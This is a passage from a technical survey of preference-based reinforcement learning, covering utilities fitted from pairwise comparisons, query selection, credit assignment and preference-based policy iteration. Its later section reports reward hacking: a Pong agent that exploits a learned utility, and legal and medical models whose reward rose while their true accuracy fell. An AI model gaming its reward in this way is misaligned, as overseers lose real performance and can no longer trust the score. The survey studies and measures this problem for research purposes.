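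Setting U(C) to 0 was arbitrary. Utilities of 12.23, 10.85 and 10 have the same differences, so they give the same predictions. The comparisons identify only these differences, so they don't show that route C is worthless or that A is 2.6 times as good as B. The unit is also a convention. If we multiplied d by ½ in the logistic formula, the fitted utilities would double and the predictions would stay the same. Neither choice affects which policy is best, because adding a constant to every trajectory's utility, or multiplying every utility by a positive number, doesn't change the order of the policies' expected utilities.

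The choice of loss function matters. The table gives the utilities from three methods, with C at 0 in each. For the Gaussian model, I set √2σ to 1 and used the same two pairs. I gave the ranking support vector machine a separate weight for each route, equal numbers of judgements for each pair, and only a weak penalty on large weights.

| Method | A | B | C | Predicted share for A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
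| Bradley-Terry | 2.23 | 0.85 | 0 | 90% |
| Gaussian | 1.37 | 0.52 | 0 | 91% |
| Ranking support vector machine | 2 | 1 | 0 | No prediction |

The support vector machine spaces the routes evenly because the hinge loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1, whether the majority preferring a route is 70% or 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry utilities, a policy that takes route A or C with equal chances has a higher expected utility than one that always takes B (1.12 against 0.85). Under the support vector machine's utilities, the two policies are equally good. The judges were not asked about the gamble between A and C, so the answer comes from the assumption about how disagreement relates to utility.

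That assumption can fail. An 80% majority might mean that everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes errs, or that four people in five strongly prefer A and the fifth strongly prefers B. The Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 1.39 in both cases. If everyone had chosen A every time, the best-fitting gap would have been infinite, so in practice the algorithm needs a penalty on large weights or a prior assumption about their size.

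### One estimate or a posterior

A single set of utilities is a reasonable summary of many judgements of three routes, but robots often have to learn from far fewer comparisons than there are weights. In the example with minutes and bumps, the judge's preference for the faster run shows only that the judge minds one bump less than two extra minutes. A bump could be as bad as ten extra seconds or as bad as a minute and fifty seconds. A single estimate picks one of these values and doesn't show that the others fit equally well.

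A Bayesian method keeps all of them. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights and multiplies it by the likelihood of each comparison:

Pr(θ | comparisons) ∝ Pr(θ) × ∏ᵢ P(comparisonᵢ | θ)

The result is the posterior distribution. Its exact form is usually too complicated to work with, so the algorithm approximates it with samples. For one robot, Akrour and colleagues drew 50,000 random weight vectors. After each answer, the algorithm multiplied each vector's importance by the probability of that answer given that vector.

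A trajectory's score is then its average utility over the posterior. If the utility is linear, this equals its utility under the average weights, so for scoring, the posterior adds little beyond a different single estimate. The posterior is mainly useful for choosing which question to ask next, because it shows where the plausible weight vectors disagree.

### Choosing the next question

Suppose the judge has seen several runs, and the best so far is τ\*. The algorithm can show one new run τ, and the judge will keep whichever of the two is better. The expected utility of selection is the average utility of the run the judge keeps:

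EUS(τ) = E_θ[ max( U_θ(τ), U_θ(τ\*) ) ]

For example, suppose the best run so far, τ\*, has a utility of 5 under every weight vector in the posterior. A cautious new run has a utility of 6 under all of them. An unusual one has a utility of 10 under half of them and 0 under the other half, so its average utility is 5. The cautious run has an expected utility of selection of 6. The unusual run has ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, because the judge can fall back on τ\* if the unusual run's utility is 0. The algorithm therefore shows the unusual run, although its average utility is lower. The judge's answer will also eliminate half of the weight vectors, whereas an answer about the cautious run would eliminate none.

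The only loss this calculation includes from a bad run is the judge's time. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a real robot can break something while demonstrating an unusual run.

Ideally, the algorithm would choose the pair of runs that maximizes the utility of the best behaviour it could find after the judge answers, whether or not the judge had seen that behaviour. Evaluating one pair this way would require finding the best policy twice, once for each possible answer. Akrour and colleagues drew on an earlier proof that, if the judge makes no mistakes, the best pair by the expected utility of selection is also the best by this ideal criterion. They then proved that, under their piecewise noise model, using the expected utility of selection instead loses at most about M/20 in utility.

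### Robots that learn from rankings

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag developed these ideas in several systems, starting with *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They had in mind swarms of small robots, for which a designer often can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do.

In their 2011 system, a neural network with 121 weights controls the robot. A tiny change to one of these weights can completely alter what the robot does, so they would make poor features for the utility function. The algorithm instead groups similar combinations of sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. A ranking support vector machine then finds a weight for each cluster. Clusters that no robot has visited get a weight of zero, so the fitted utility doesn't reward exploring them. To encourage exploration, the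 researchers added a bonus for policies that visited different clusters from those visited by earlier policies.

One task was to cross a maze in which most open areas looked the same to the robot's short-range sensors. A program acted as the judge and ranked runs by how soon the robot reached the far end or how close it got. With a learned utility, the robot reached the far end after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used only the judge's rankings. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the search needed about a tenth as many demonstrations with the learned utility as without it. In a small grid world, however, a search that looked only for new behaviour did better, finding the best policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for the search with the learned utility.

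The number of demonstrations is a low estimate of the judge's work, because the judge ranked each new run against all the earlier ones. A ranking of 39 runs contains 741 ordered pairs, though a person could place a new run in a sorted list with a few comparisons. The researchers ran these experiments in a simulator, although they had designed the method for robots without one.

In *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers replaced the exploration bonus with an approximation to the expected utility of selection, and the judge compared each new run only with the best so far. APRIL considers the weight vectors that agree with every answer. A candidate run divides them into two groups, those that rank it above the current best and those that rank it below. Averaging over each group would take too long, so APRIL adds each possible answer to the data in turn, refits the support vector machine and uses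 the resulting weights to represent the group that agrees with that answer. APRIL does not model mistakes by the judge.

They tested APRIL on a version of Zhao and colleagues' cancer problem and on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. Averaged over 101 runs, APRIL matched it after 15 comparisons on both tasks. Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, summarized this by saying that one demonstration, the best of 1,000 trajectories, was worth about 15 bits of feedback. Sebag also reported that APRIL clearly improved on the 2011 system on the cancer task.

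In the cancer experiment, the comparisons again came from a program. It preferred the treatment with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months, so the researchers had already fixed the trade-off between the two at one to one. The experiment shows that an algorithm can recover a given trade-off from a few comparisons, but it doesn't show that doctors' comparisons would reflect a consistent trade-off.

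In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour and colleagues judged the robot's runs themselves. They watched a small wheeled robot try to drive up to another robot, and touched its front or back sensors to tell it whether a run was better or worse than the previous best. In all five trials, the robot learned to reach its target within five comparisons. In one trial, the judge mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the target. The weight for having nothing in view then rose above all the others and the robot went astray, but it recovered after one more comparison. This is encouraging evidence that the noise model works with real people, though five trials judged by the system's own designers are an easy test.

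Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, applied the same posterior and noise model to a wider set of tasks.

| Task | Judge | Trials averaged | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a square in a 25-square grid | Simulated | 21 | 30 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Simulated | 48 | 2 |
| Keep a bicycle upright | Simulated | 21 | 15 |
| Move a Nao humanoid robot to a target pose, 13 states | Not stated | 5 | 10 |
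| The same with 20 states | Not stated | 5 | 24 |

An earlier method that kept a posterior over policies needed about 15 comparisons for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. The low numbers in the table include only the judge's answers. To learn how actions change the state, the algorithm also used 1,000 randomly sampled steps for the grid and the Nao, and 33,000 for the pole.

In the grid experiment, the researchers varied how error-prone the simulated judge was and how error-prone the algorithm assumed it to be. Surprisingly, the judge made more mistakes when the algorithm underestimated the judge's reliability. The algorithm then gave each answer less weight and learned more slowly, so it kept showing the judge poor runs, which were hard to tell apart. The researchers never had the algorithm overestimate the judge's reliability, so the effect of doing so remains unknown. Some allowance for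 error is clearly necessary with people. In a poster on the work, Akrour and colleagues noted that every expert had made mistakes, themselves included.

Most of the judges in these experiments were programs that ranked runs by a formula, so some utility function was certain to explain their answers, at least before the researchers added noise. People's judgements may not fit any utility function, and can even form cycles.

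### What a learned utility saves and what it costs

The main advantage of a utility function is that it can score new behaviour without asking the judge again. In the maze, the 2011 system ran and scored about 70 candidate policies between demonstrations and showed the judge only the best of them, which is why it needed so few demonstrations. This saves the judge's time but not the robot's, because the robot still has to run every candidate.

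The main difficulty with a linear utility is choosing the features. If a judge dislikes noise and the features record only minutes and bumps, no choice of weights can express that preference. Good features can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Programming by Feedback*, the pole task took two comparisons with nine features, each measuring how long the pole spent near a particular combination of angle and speed. The grid task took 30 with a separate feature for each square, which Akrour and colleagues attributed to the features not representing which squares were next to each other. Clustering the robot's sensor readings avoids designing features by hand, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as the clusters become finer.

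More flexible functions, such as kernel methods, regression trees and deep neural networks, need less preparation but usually more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. Wirth and colleagues describe a robot arm that learned to hand a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running. Its utility function was a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The function took the controller's settings as input, so the algorithm could score a new controller without running it. Performance levelled off after about 80 updates. But Gaussian processes need a lot of computation and many more samples as the number of settings grows, so this approach would probably not work for a large neural network.

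A good fit to the comparisons does not guarantee a good policy. Wirth and colleagues point out that it is unclear in general how the loss on the utility function relates to the loss on the policy, because the policy also depends on how actions change the state. A function can correctly order every pair the judge saw and still give a high score to behaviour that the judge never saw and would have rejected.

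## From a utility function to a policy

A utility function can score a trajectory, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing actions. That rule depends on what the function measures. Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of utility. Here, φ(s) lists the features of a state s, and ψ(τ) lists the features of a trajectory τ.

| Kind of utility | Formula | How the agent gets a policy | Known dynamics | Transfer to another environment |
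| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-based: how well things should go from a state onward | U(s) = θ · φ(s) | Take the action with the best expected next state | Required | Difficult |
| Return-based: how good a whole trajectory is | U(τ) = θ · ψ(τ) | Try out policies and keep those that score highest | Not required, but the search takes many runs | Depends on the features |
| Reward-based: how good a single step is | U(τ) = Σₜ U(sₜ, aₜ) | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Not required | Easy |

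A value-based utility comes from long-term comparisons of states. The judge has already considered the future, so the agent only has to look one step ahead:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) U(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction and each minute of travel reduces utility by 1. The lift is two minutes from the destination, so its utility is −2, and the ramp is five minutes away, so its utility is −5. If the robot turns left, it reaches the lift 90% of the time and skids onto the ramp 10% of the time, so the expected utility is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. If it turns right, it always reaches the ramp, so the expected utility is −5. The robot should turn left, but it can only work this out if it knows the probabilities. The rules of a board game specify them, but a robot usually has to estimate them.

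With a return-based utility, no formula gives the best action in a state. The algorithm runs a policy, scores the whole trajectory, changes the policy's parameters and tries again. The search is slow because each run produces only one score, which doesn't show how much each step contributed. Wirth and colleagues consider this method practical for policies with fewer than about a hundred parameters, and researchers often use a simulator for the runs. Some methods for robot arms instead plan a path in a model of the arm. The model must be accurate, because the planner may otherwise choose a path that works only in the model.

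A reward-based utility can replace the reward function in any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Many of these algorithms learn from experience and don't require a model of the dynamics.

The three kinds of utility transfer differently if the lift breaks down. The robot would now have to turn back at the lift, and the destination is eight minutes away. The value-based utility of the lift is still −2, so the robot still turns left. A reward-based utility of −1 per minute remains correct, and the robot can learn the new best route without asking the judge anything. A return-based utility that counts minutes and bumps also remains correct, although the algorithm has to search for a policy again. But if the return-based utility takes the controller's settings as input, as with the robot arm that handed over bottles, the same settings may produce different behaviour in a new environment.

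### Dividing the credit among steps

To learn a reward-based utility from trajectory comparisons, the algorithm has to solve the credit assignment problem. Suppose one run crosses the lobby and takes the lift, while another crosses the yard and takes the stairs. People prefer the first run 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives one equation for four unknown numbers:

U(lobby) + U(lift) − U(yard) − U(stairs) = 1.39

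Each row of the table satisfies it. The last column shows what the row implies about two runs that nobody has judged.

| Lobby | Lift | Yard | Stairs | Advantage of lobby and stairs over yard and lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 | 4.61 |

All four rows fit the data equally well, but they don't all rank the new runs the same way. An algorithm that penalizes large weights will choose the third row, which spreads the credit evenly. This choice comes from the penalty, since the judges gave no evidence that the lobby and the lift matter equally.

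Comparing two runs that both take the lift, one through the lobby and one through the yard, can settle the question because the lift's utility cancels out. If people are evenly split between the two runs, the lobby and the yard have the same utility, and the full 1.39 must come from the difference between the lift and the stairs.

Some ambiguity remains, but it is harmless. We could add 1 to both the lobby and the yard and subtract 1 from both the lift and the stairs. Every complete run would keep the same total, so the best route would stay the same and we could not detect the change by comparing complete runs.

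Runs in real tasks can have hundreds of steps, and the steps rarely cancel so neatly. Shared features between steps help, because a comparison then also provides evidence about similar steps elsewhere. Short clips help too, since they have fewer steps to divide the credit among. Methods that learn preferences between actions face the same problem and handle it differently, as the next section explains.

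### When the judge sees more than the state records

Adding up the utilities of individual steps relies on the Markov assumption. Here, this means that a step's value to the judge depends only on the recorded state and action, not on what happened earlier. Wirth and colleagues point out that this assumption easily fails if the judge knows more about the situation than the recorded state includes.

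For example, a robot has to collect a parcel from the mail room and take it to an office. The judge can see the parcel, but the state records only the robot's position. The judge prefers a run that visits the mail room before the office to one that visits the office first. Both runs contain the same two positions, so their summed utilities are equal whatever utilities the algorithm assigns to them. The model predicts that the judge will choose each run half the time, and more comparisons of this pair won't change that prediction.

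Other comparisons can then mislead the algorithm. Suppose the judge prefers a run that reaches the office through the mail room to one that reaches it along an empty corridor. The office appears in both runs, so its utility cancels out and the algorithm credits the mail room for the delivery. If the mail room's utility is positive, a robot that maximizes the sum can raise its score by returning there repeatedly.

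Recording whether the robot is carrying the parcel solves both problems, because arriving at the office with the parcel and arriving without it become different states. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave the utility function the last four frames so it could take recent events into account. For cases where more of the past matters, they suggested a recurrent network, which can process a whole history. A return-based utility also avoids the problem, because "the parcel arrived" can be a feature of the whole run. But then the algorithm has to use the slower search over policies.

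### Grandmasters' notes as training data

Chess suits a value-based utility because the rules determine what every move does. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017) describes in detail a study in which Wirth and Fürnkranz learned to evaluate positions from the symbols that annotators, many of them grandmasters, attach to moves and positions. They found 86,767 annotated games in a commercial database and extracted 5.05 million comparisons of positions and 190,000 comparisons of moves. They treated each comparison of moves as a comparison of the positions the moves led to. They compared positions only within a game because one annotator may call an advantage decisive that another would call moderate.

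A ranking support vector machine then fitted weights to features from Cuckoo, an open-source chess program, and the learned weights replaced the program's hand-tuned ones. To choose a move, the program searches several moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best position it can reach if the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program.

Wirth and Fürnkranz measured playing strength with Elo ratings, where a player with a 100-point lead can expect to win about five games in eight. In a first test, the program trained only on the move comparisons was clearly stronger than a program with random weights (rated 2332) but much weaker than the original (rated 2966). The far more numerous position comparisons gave much better results, and adding the move comparisons did not improve them further.

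The learned weights showed a problem with the data. The weight on material, the difference in value between the two sides' pieces, was 13% of its value in the original program, while the weight on threatened pieces was 2.8 times its original value. Annotators mostly comment on interesting positions, so when a player is a queen down in an annotated position, the queen was often sacrificed deliberately. Positions in which a player has simply lost a queen are too clear to need a comment, so they were rare in the data. To correct this, Wirth and Fürnkranz took positions that were already lost and removed another piece from the losing side, which created clearly worse positions to compare. The weight on material rose to 34% of its original value, and the program played better.

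Wirth and colleagues report that the best results required 2.12 million comparisons and 15 features (the thesis lists 16). The comparisons correspond to about a quarter of the annotated games, with the artificial positions included. With so few features, more games hardly helped. A version with 650 features kept improving with more data but remained weaker.

Even the best version did not reach the strength of the original program. Wirth attributes this to noise in the annotations. The original program's evaluation matched only 61% to 69% of the comparisons between neighbouring grades, depending on the grades, but 83% of those between the two extreme grades. Switching from the hinge loss to a logistic one, which is less sensitive to mistakes, improved the play substantially. After Wirth discarded every comparison that contradicted the original evaluation, the algorithm recovered that evaluation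 even from a random tenth of the data.

That last test shows that the games contained enough information to learn the original weights. Because it uses the original program as the standard, it can't establish whether the discarded comparisons were mistakes. Some may have been sound judgements that a weighted sum of 16 features cannot express.

### Learning without known dynamics

*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) presents a method for tasks where the dynamics are unknown and the actions can be continuous. The method learns a reward-based utility and stores every step the agent takes. When a new comparison changes the utility, the algorithm recalculates the utility of the stored steps and estimates a new Q-function from them. Old runs therefore remain useful, even though the judge never compared most of them.

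The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values:

new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp( Q(s, a) / η )

The number η controls the size of the shift. If two actions are equally probable and their Q-values differ by 1, the probability of the better one rises to 73% when η is 1 but only to 55% when η is 5. The algorithm chooses η to keep the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the old and new policies differ, below a fixed limit. Because the policy changes gradually, the agent keeps trying varied behaviour, which gives the judge informative pairs to compare.

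In each round the agent made ten runs, and the judge answered one question (two in the first round). The judge was a program that compared the runs by their true returns, so the experiments involved no people and no mistakes. There were four tasks:

- In the 25-square grid from *Programming by Feedback*, the method did better than the earlier one, with about 25 comparisons.
- On the bicycle task, it trained for 25 rounds.
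- In the swing-up task, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, it trained for 40 rounds. Every version struggled to get past a score of about −1,900.
- On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, the median score after 15 rounds was −211.3. An earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz, which learns preferences between actions, scored −385.2 under the same conditions.

The acrobot result is the paper's clearest evidence that a utility function makes better use of a few comparisons than a preference model does. However, an untrained policy rarely finishes the task within the 500 steps allowed, which leaves nothing to compare, so the researchers ensured that every trial produced a usable comparison within three rounds.

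A simple linear program fitted the utility function in less than 0.1 seconds and performed well on most tasks. Sampling from a posterior took between 80 and 150 seconds and brought little benefit for these noise-free comparisons.

Wirth notes in the thesis that, with any method of this kind, an old policy may score better than the current one when the utility changes. The later version of the algorithm therefore re-scores all its earlier policies after each update and continues from the best one.

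### Deep networks for robots and Atari games

The feature lists in these experiments had at most 700 entries. Christiano and colleagues instead used deep neural networks for both the policy and the step utilities, which let the system learn Atari games from the screen. Three processes run in parallel. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward, people compare pairs of clips, and the utility network learns from all the comparisons collected so far. The agent adjusts its policy with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more probable if it leads to more reward than expected. These methods work without known dynamics and fairly well with a reward that changes during training.

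The researchers trained three utility networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. They asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. Disagreement is a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

In the standard versions of several robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, so an agent could learn something about the goal from the length of its runs. Christiano and colleagues also removed this source of information by making the runs equally long, so the agent had to learn from comparisons that falling was bad.

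On the eight robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were nearly enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning. Contractors unfamiliar with the system judged six of the tasks, and one of the researchers judged the other two. The researchers also used a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was anywhere from half as useful to just as useful as one from the program. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned utility also assigned value to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which made the task easier to learn.

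People even did better than the program on one task, which involved a four-legged robot called Ant. They had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance turned out to be useful.

The Atari games were harder. On Beam Rider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 comparisons from the program matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On Breakout they reached a score of about 20, or 50 with more comparisons, but never matched it. On most games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as those trained on the same number from the program, or slightly worse. The exception was the racing game Enduro, where an agent rarely overtakes other cars by chance. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than one that learned from the game's own score. Each result with human judges comes from a single training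 run, so small differences could be due to luck.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and assessed success by watching the results.

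### How a policy exploits errors in the utility

Training a policy means searching for behaviour that the learned utility function scores highly. Behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the function overestimates its utility.

Suppose 100 possible behaviours have true utilities between 0 and 5. The learned utility is exactly right about 99 of them and overrates the remaining one, which is poor, by 10. Its average error is 0.1, and it ranks at least 98% of random pairs correctly, since only 2% include the overrated behaviour. But that behaviour has the highest learned utility, so a policy that maximizes learned utility will always choose it.

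Errors do this kind of damage only if they favour behaviour that the training can find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere. Maximizing it does no harm, because it still ranks all behaviour correctly.

The risk grows as the policy changes. Early comparisons cover the behaviour of an untrained agent, so the utility is most reliable for such behaviour. As training proceeds, the agent reaches states that no judge has seen, where the utility is largely a guess. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The learned utility matched only part of the true reward. The judge was the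 error-free program, so human mistakes cannot explain the failure.

Fresh comparisons help because the new clips come from the current policy and show the judge whatever that policy has begun to exploit. Shown an endless volley and a clip in which the agent wins a point, the judge can prefer the winning clip, and the utility network then learns to assign higher utility to winning points. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues requested comparisons most often at the start, to get a reasonable utility quickly, and then gradually less often.

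Wirth and colleagues note that some algorithms fully optimize the policy before asking the judge a new question. This saves the judge's time, but the learned utility is unreliable early in training, so the agent may spend many runs perfecting behaviour that a single comparison would have ruled out.

### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when the learned score rises while true performance falls. Measuring it requires a second score that the policy is not trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell.

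*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model trained on medical questions. The reward was based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. At first, both the training score and a separate gold score improved. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training score kept rising, to 72%. This reward did not come from comparisons, so the problem is not specific to utilities learned from them.

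True performance can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. Some of that drop could be chance with so few questions, but a test on 320 questions confirmed the decline. After training, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy began to fall when the policy had barely moved from its starting point, so a small KL divergence does not rule out a loss of true performance.

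A limit on each update, like the one Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann used in 2016, offers even less protection, because many small updates can add up to a large change. Developers of language models often penalize the total distance from the starting policy instead. They can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

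## Learning the preference relation itself

The methods in this section learn to predict which of two actions the expert prefers, without fitting a utility function.

### Why rank the actions?

Fürnkranz and colleagues chose to rank the actions as a compromise between fitting numerical utilities and predicting only the best action. Learning a ranking also requires less information from the training data than either alternative.

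Numerical utilities can be hard to obtain. In a board game, a player may see by looking a few moves ahead that one move is better than another, but the numerical result is known only at the end of the game.

A policy that names only the best action is hard to train, because each training example requires one action to beat all the others. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left, go straight on or turn right. The first two lead to equally good routes and the third to a dead end. No single action is best, so the junction provides no training example. An algorithm that learns a ranking can still use two of the three comparisons, since turning left and going straight on are both clearly better than turning right.

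### Preference-based policy iteration

Fürnkranz and colleagues built on approximate policy iteration, a method that Lagoudakis and Parr had introduced in 2003. It trains a classifier to name the best action in each state. The preference-based version replaces this classifier with a ranking and works as follows:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, take each available action and then follow the current policy to the end of the run. Repeat this several times, since chance can affect the outcome.
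3. Compare the outcomes for every pair of actions. If a statistical test shows that one action did significantly better, record a comparison.
4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier that predicts from the state which of the two is better.
5. Let the classifiers vote. The new policy takes the action with the most votes in each state.
6. Repeat from the first step with the new policy, until it stops improving or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

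The test in the third step filters out differences that are probably due to luck. The algorithm discards the old comparisons after each round because each comparison depends on the policy that finishes the run.

### How the classifiers vote

Each classifier gives a number f(a, b) between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favours action a over action b, with f(b, a) = 1 − f(a, b). An action's total is the sum over all the other actions:

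F(a) = Σ f(a, b), summed over every b ≠ a

To apply this to the robot's three routes, we can treat the choice of route as an action and the share of judgements as the classifier's output.

| Route | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | 0.4 |

The policy takes route A. If each classifier instead gave one whole vote to the route it predicts is better, the totals would be 2, 1 and 0. The order would be the same here, but a prediction of 51% would count as much as one of 99%. Wirth and colleagues note that weighted votes reflect how uncertain each prediction is, which helps the agent explore more efficiently.

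These classifiers do not have to agree with a single set of utilities. We saw earlier that no utilities could reproduce all three shares if people preferred A to C only 60% of the time. The classifiers can output 0.6 for that pair, and the totals become 1.4, 0.9 and 0.7.

Dividing an action's total by the number of other actions gives its average probability of beating one of them, which is 85% for A in the table. Unlike a utility, the total depends on which other actions are available, so an irrelevant option can change the winner. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, always prefer B to C, and are evenly split between A and C. Then B has 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 votes and A has 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the policy takes B, but it would take A if C weren't available.

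The pairwise method also handles new actions less well than a utility function does. If a fourth route opens, a utility function based on minutes and bumps can score it immediately. The pairwise method generalizes to new states, but it has no classifier for the new route and needs comparisons between it and each of the old ones.

### Balancing a pendulum and driving up a hill

Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested the method on two standard control problems. In one, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pendulum upright, and succeeds if the pendulum stays up for more than 1,000 steps (100 simulated seconds). In the other, the mountain car problem, the car has to reach its goal in fewer than 75 steps.

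Both problems normally have three actions: full force left, full force right, and no force. The researchers also made versions with 5, 9 and 17 actions by adding intermediate forces. The more alike the actions are, the harder it is to show that one of them is best.

The experiments compared three methods that differed only in what they recorded from the simulated runs. Ordinary approximate policy iteration recorded the best action in a state if it was significantly better than every other action. The second method used the same states but recorded the result as comparisons between the best action and each of the others. The preference-based method recorded every significant comparison, including those between two poor actions. The table gives the average share of sampled states from which each method could learn anything.

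| Task | Actions | Ordinary method | Preference-based method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

The difference in usable information is even larger. Nine actions form 36 pairs, and on the pendulum task the preference-based method recorded about 20 comparisons per sampled state, while the ordinary method's examples gave the equivalent of about two.

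The extra comparisons led to better policies. With many actions, the preference-based method succeeded significantly more often than the other two and typically needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. As the number of actions grew, its highest success rate stayed about the same, while theirs fell. Since the second method also learned from pairs and its success rate still fell, the advantage must come mainly from the comparisons among lower-ranked actions rather than from the pairwise classifiers.

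All these comparisons came from simulated rewards. The program ranked one action above another if its average return was significantly higher, so the ordinary method and the preference-based one had the same data. The results show that recording all the pairs makes better use of simulated runs, but they are not evidence that the method can learn from people.

The experiments involved too many runs for a person to judge. The researchers tried each of 75 combinations of settings ten times. With nine actions, the smallest combination (10 states and 10 runs per action) required 900 runs per round, and the largest (200 states and 200 runs per action) required 360,000.

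They also tried comparing only two randomly chosen actions in each state. For a given number of comparisons, this worked about as well as trying every action. For a given number of simulated steps, it was worse, because running five actions in a state can yield ten comparisons, while running two yields at most one. The better choice therefore depends on whether simulated steps or comparisons are in shorter supply. Trying every action is better if a simulator supplies the comparisons, but if a person supplies them, judging one pair per state may work about as well.

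### Chemotherapy without a number for death

The second experiment returned to the cancer simulation in which Zhao and colleagues had set the reward for a death at −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the rewards with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

- If only one patient survives, that patient's treatment is better.
- If both die, the treatments are incomparable.
- If both survive, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity during the six months and the final tumour size, and better on at least one. Otherwise the treatments are incomparable.

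The rule doesn't require an exchange rate between tumour size and toxicity. Incomparable outcomes leave the algorithm with fewer comparisons to learn from, but it still works. A numerical reward would have ranked one outcome in each pair above the other or made the two equal.

The researchers trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients, with initial tumour sizes and toxicities drawn at random. Each month the policy chose a dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 times the maximum. For each pair of doses in a state, the program compared ten pairs of simulated treatments and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. The six pairs of doses required 60 comparisons per state, so a round would take 60,000 comparisons even with only one state per patient. This experiment therefore also depended on a program to judge the comparisons.

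Counting wins brings back some of the trade-off that the rule was meant to avoid. If one dose kills the patient in one of the ten pairs but gives slightly better results on both measures in the other nine, it wins nine to one and the algorithm prefers it. A death counts as one loss, the same as a slightly larger tumour with slightly higher toxicity. The theory in the same paper compares policies by stochastic dominance, which would not count outcomes this way.

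The researchers then tested the learned policy on 200 new simulated patients, against four policies that each gave a constant dose and one that chose doses at random. None of the six was better than another on both average toxicity and average tumour size, because higher doses shrink the tumour but are more toxic. However, no random mixture of the constant doses could improve on the learned policy's combination of the two, while a mixture could improve on the random policy's.

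They also ranked the six policies by death rate. The learned policy's average rank was significantly better than the others', but ranks do not show how many more patients survived. The comparison also left out a policy trained on Zhao and colleagues' rewards. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment schedule without assigning a number to death, but not that the schedule is better than one learned from those arbitrary rewards.

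### Learning about the middle of a run

Preference-based policy iteration uses a comparison of two runs only as evidence about their first actions. As Wirth points out, it ignores every state the runs pass through afterwards. This is wasteful if a person has to watch the whole run. Wirth and Fürnkranz addressed this in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013) by deriving several action preferences from one comparison.

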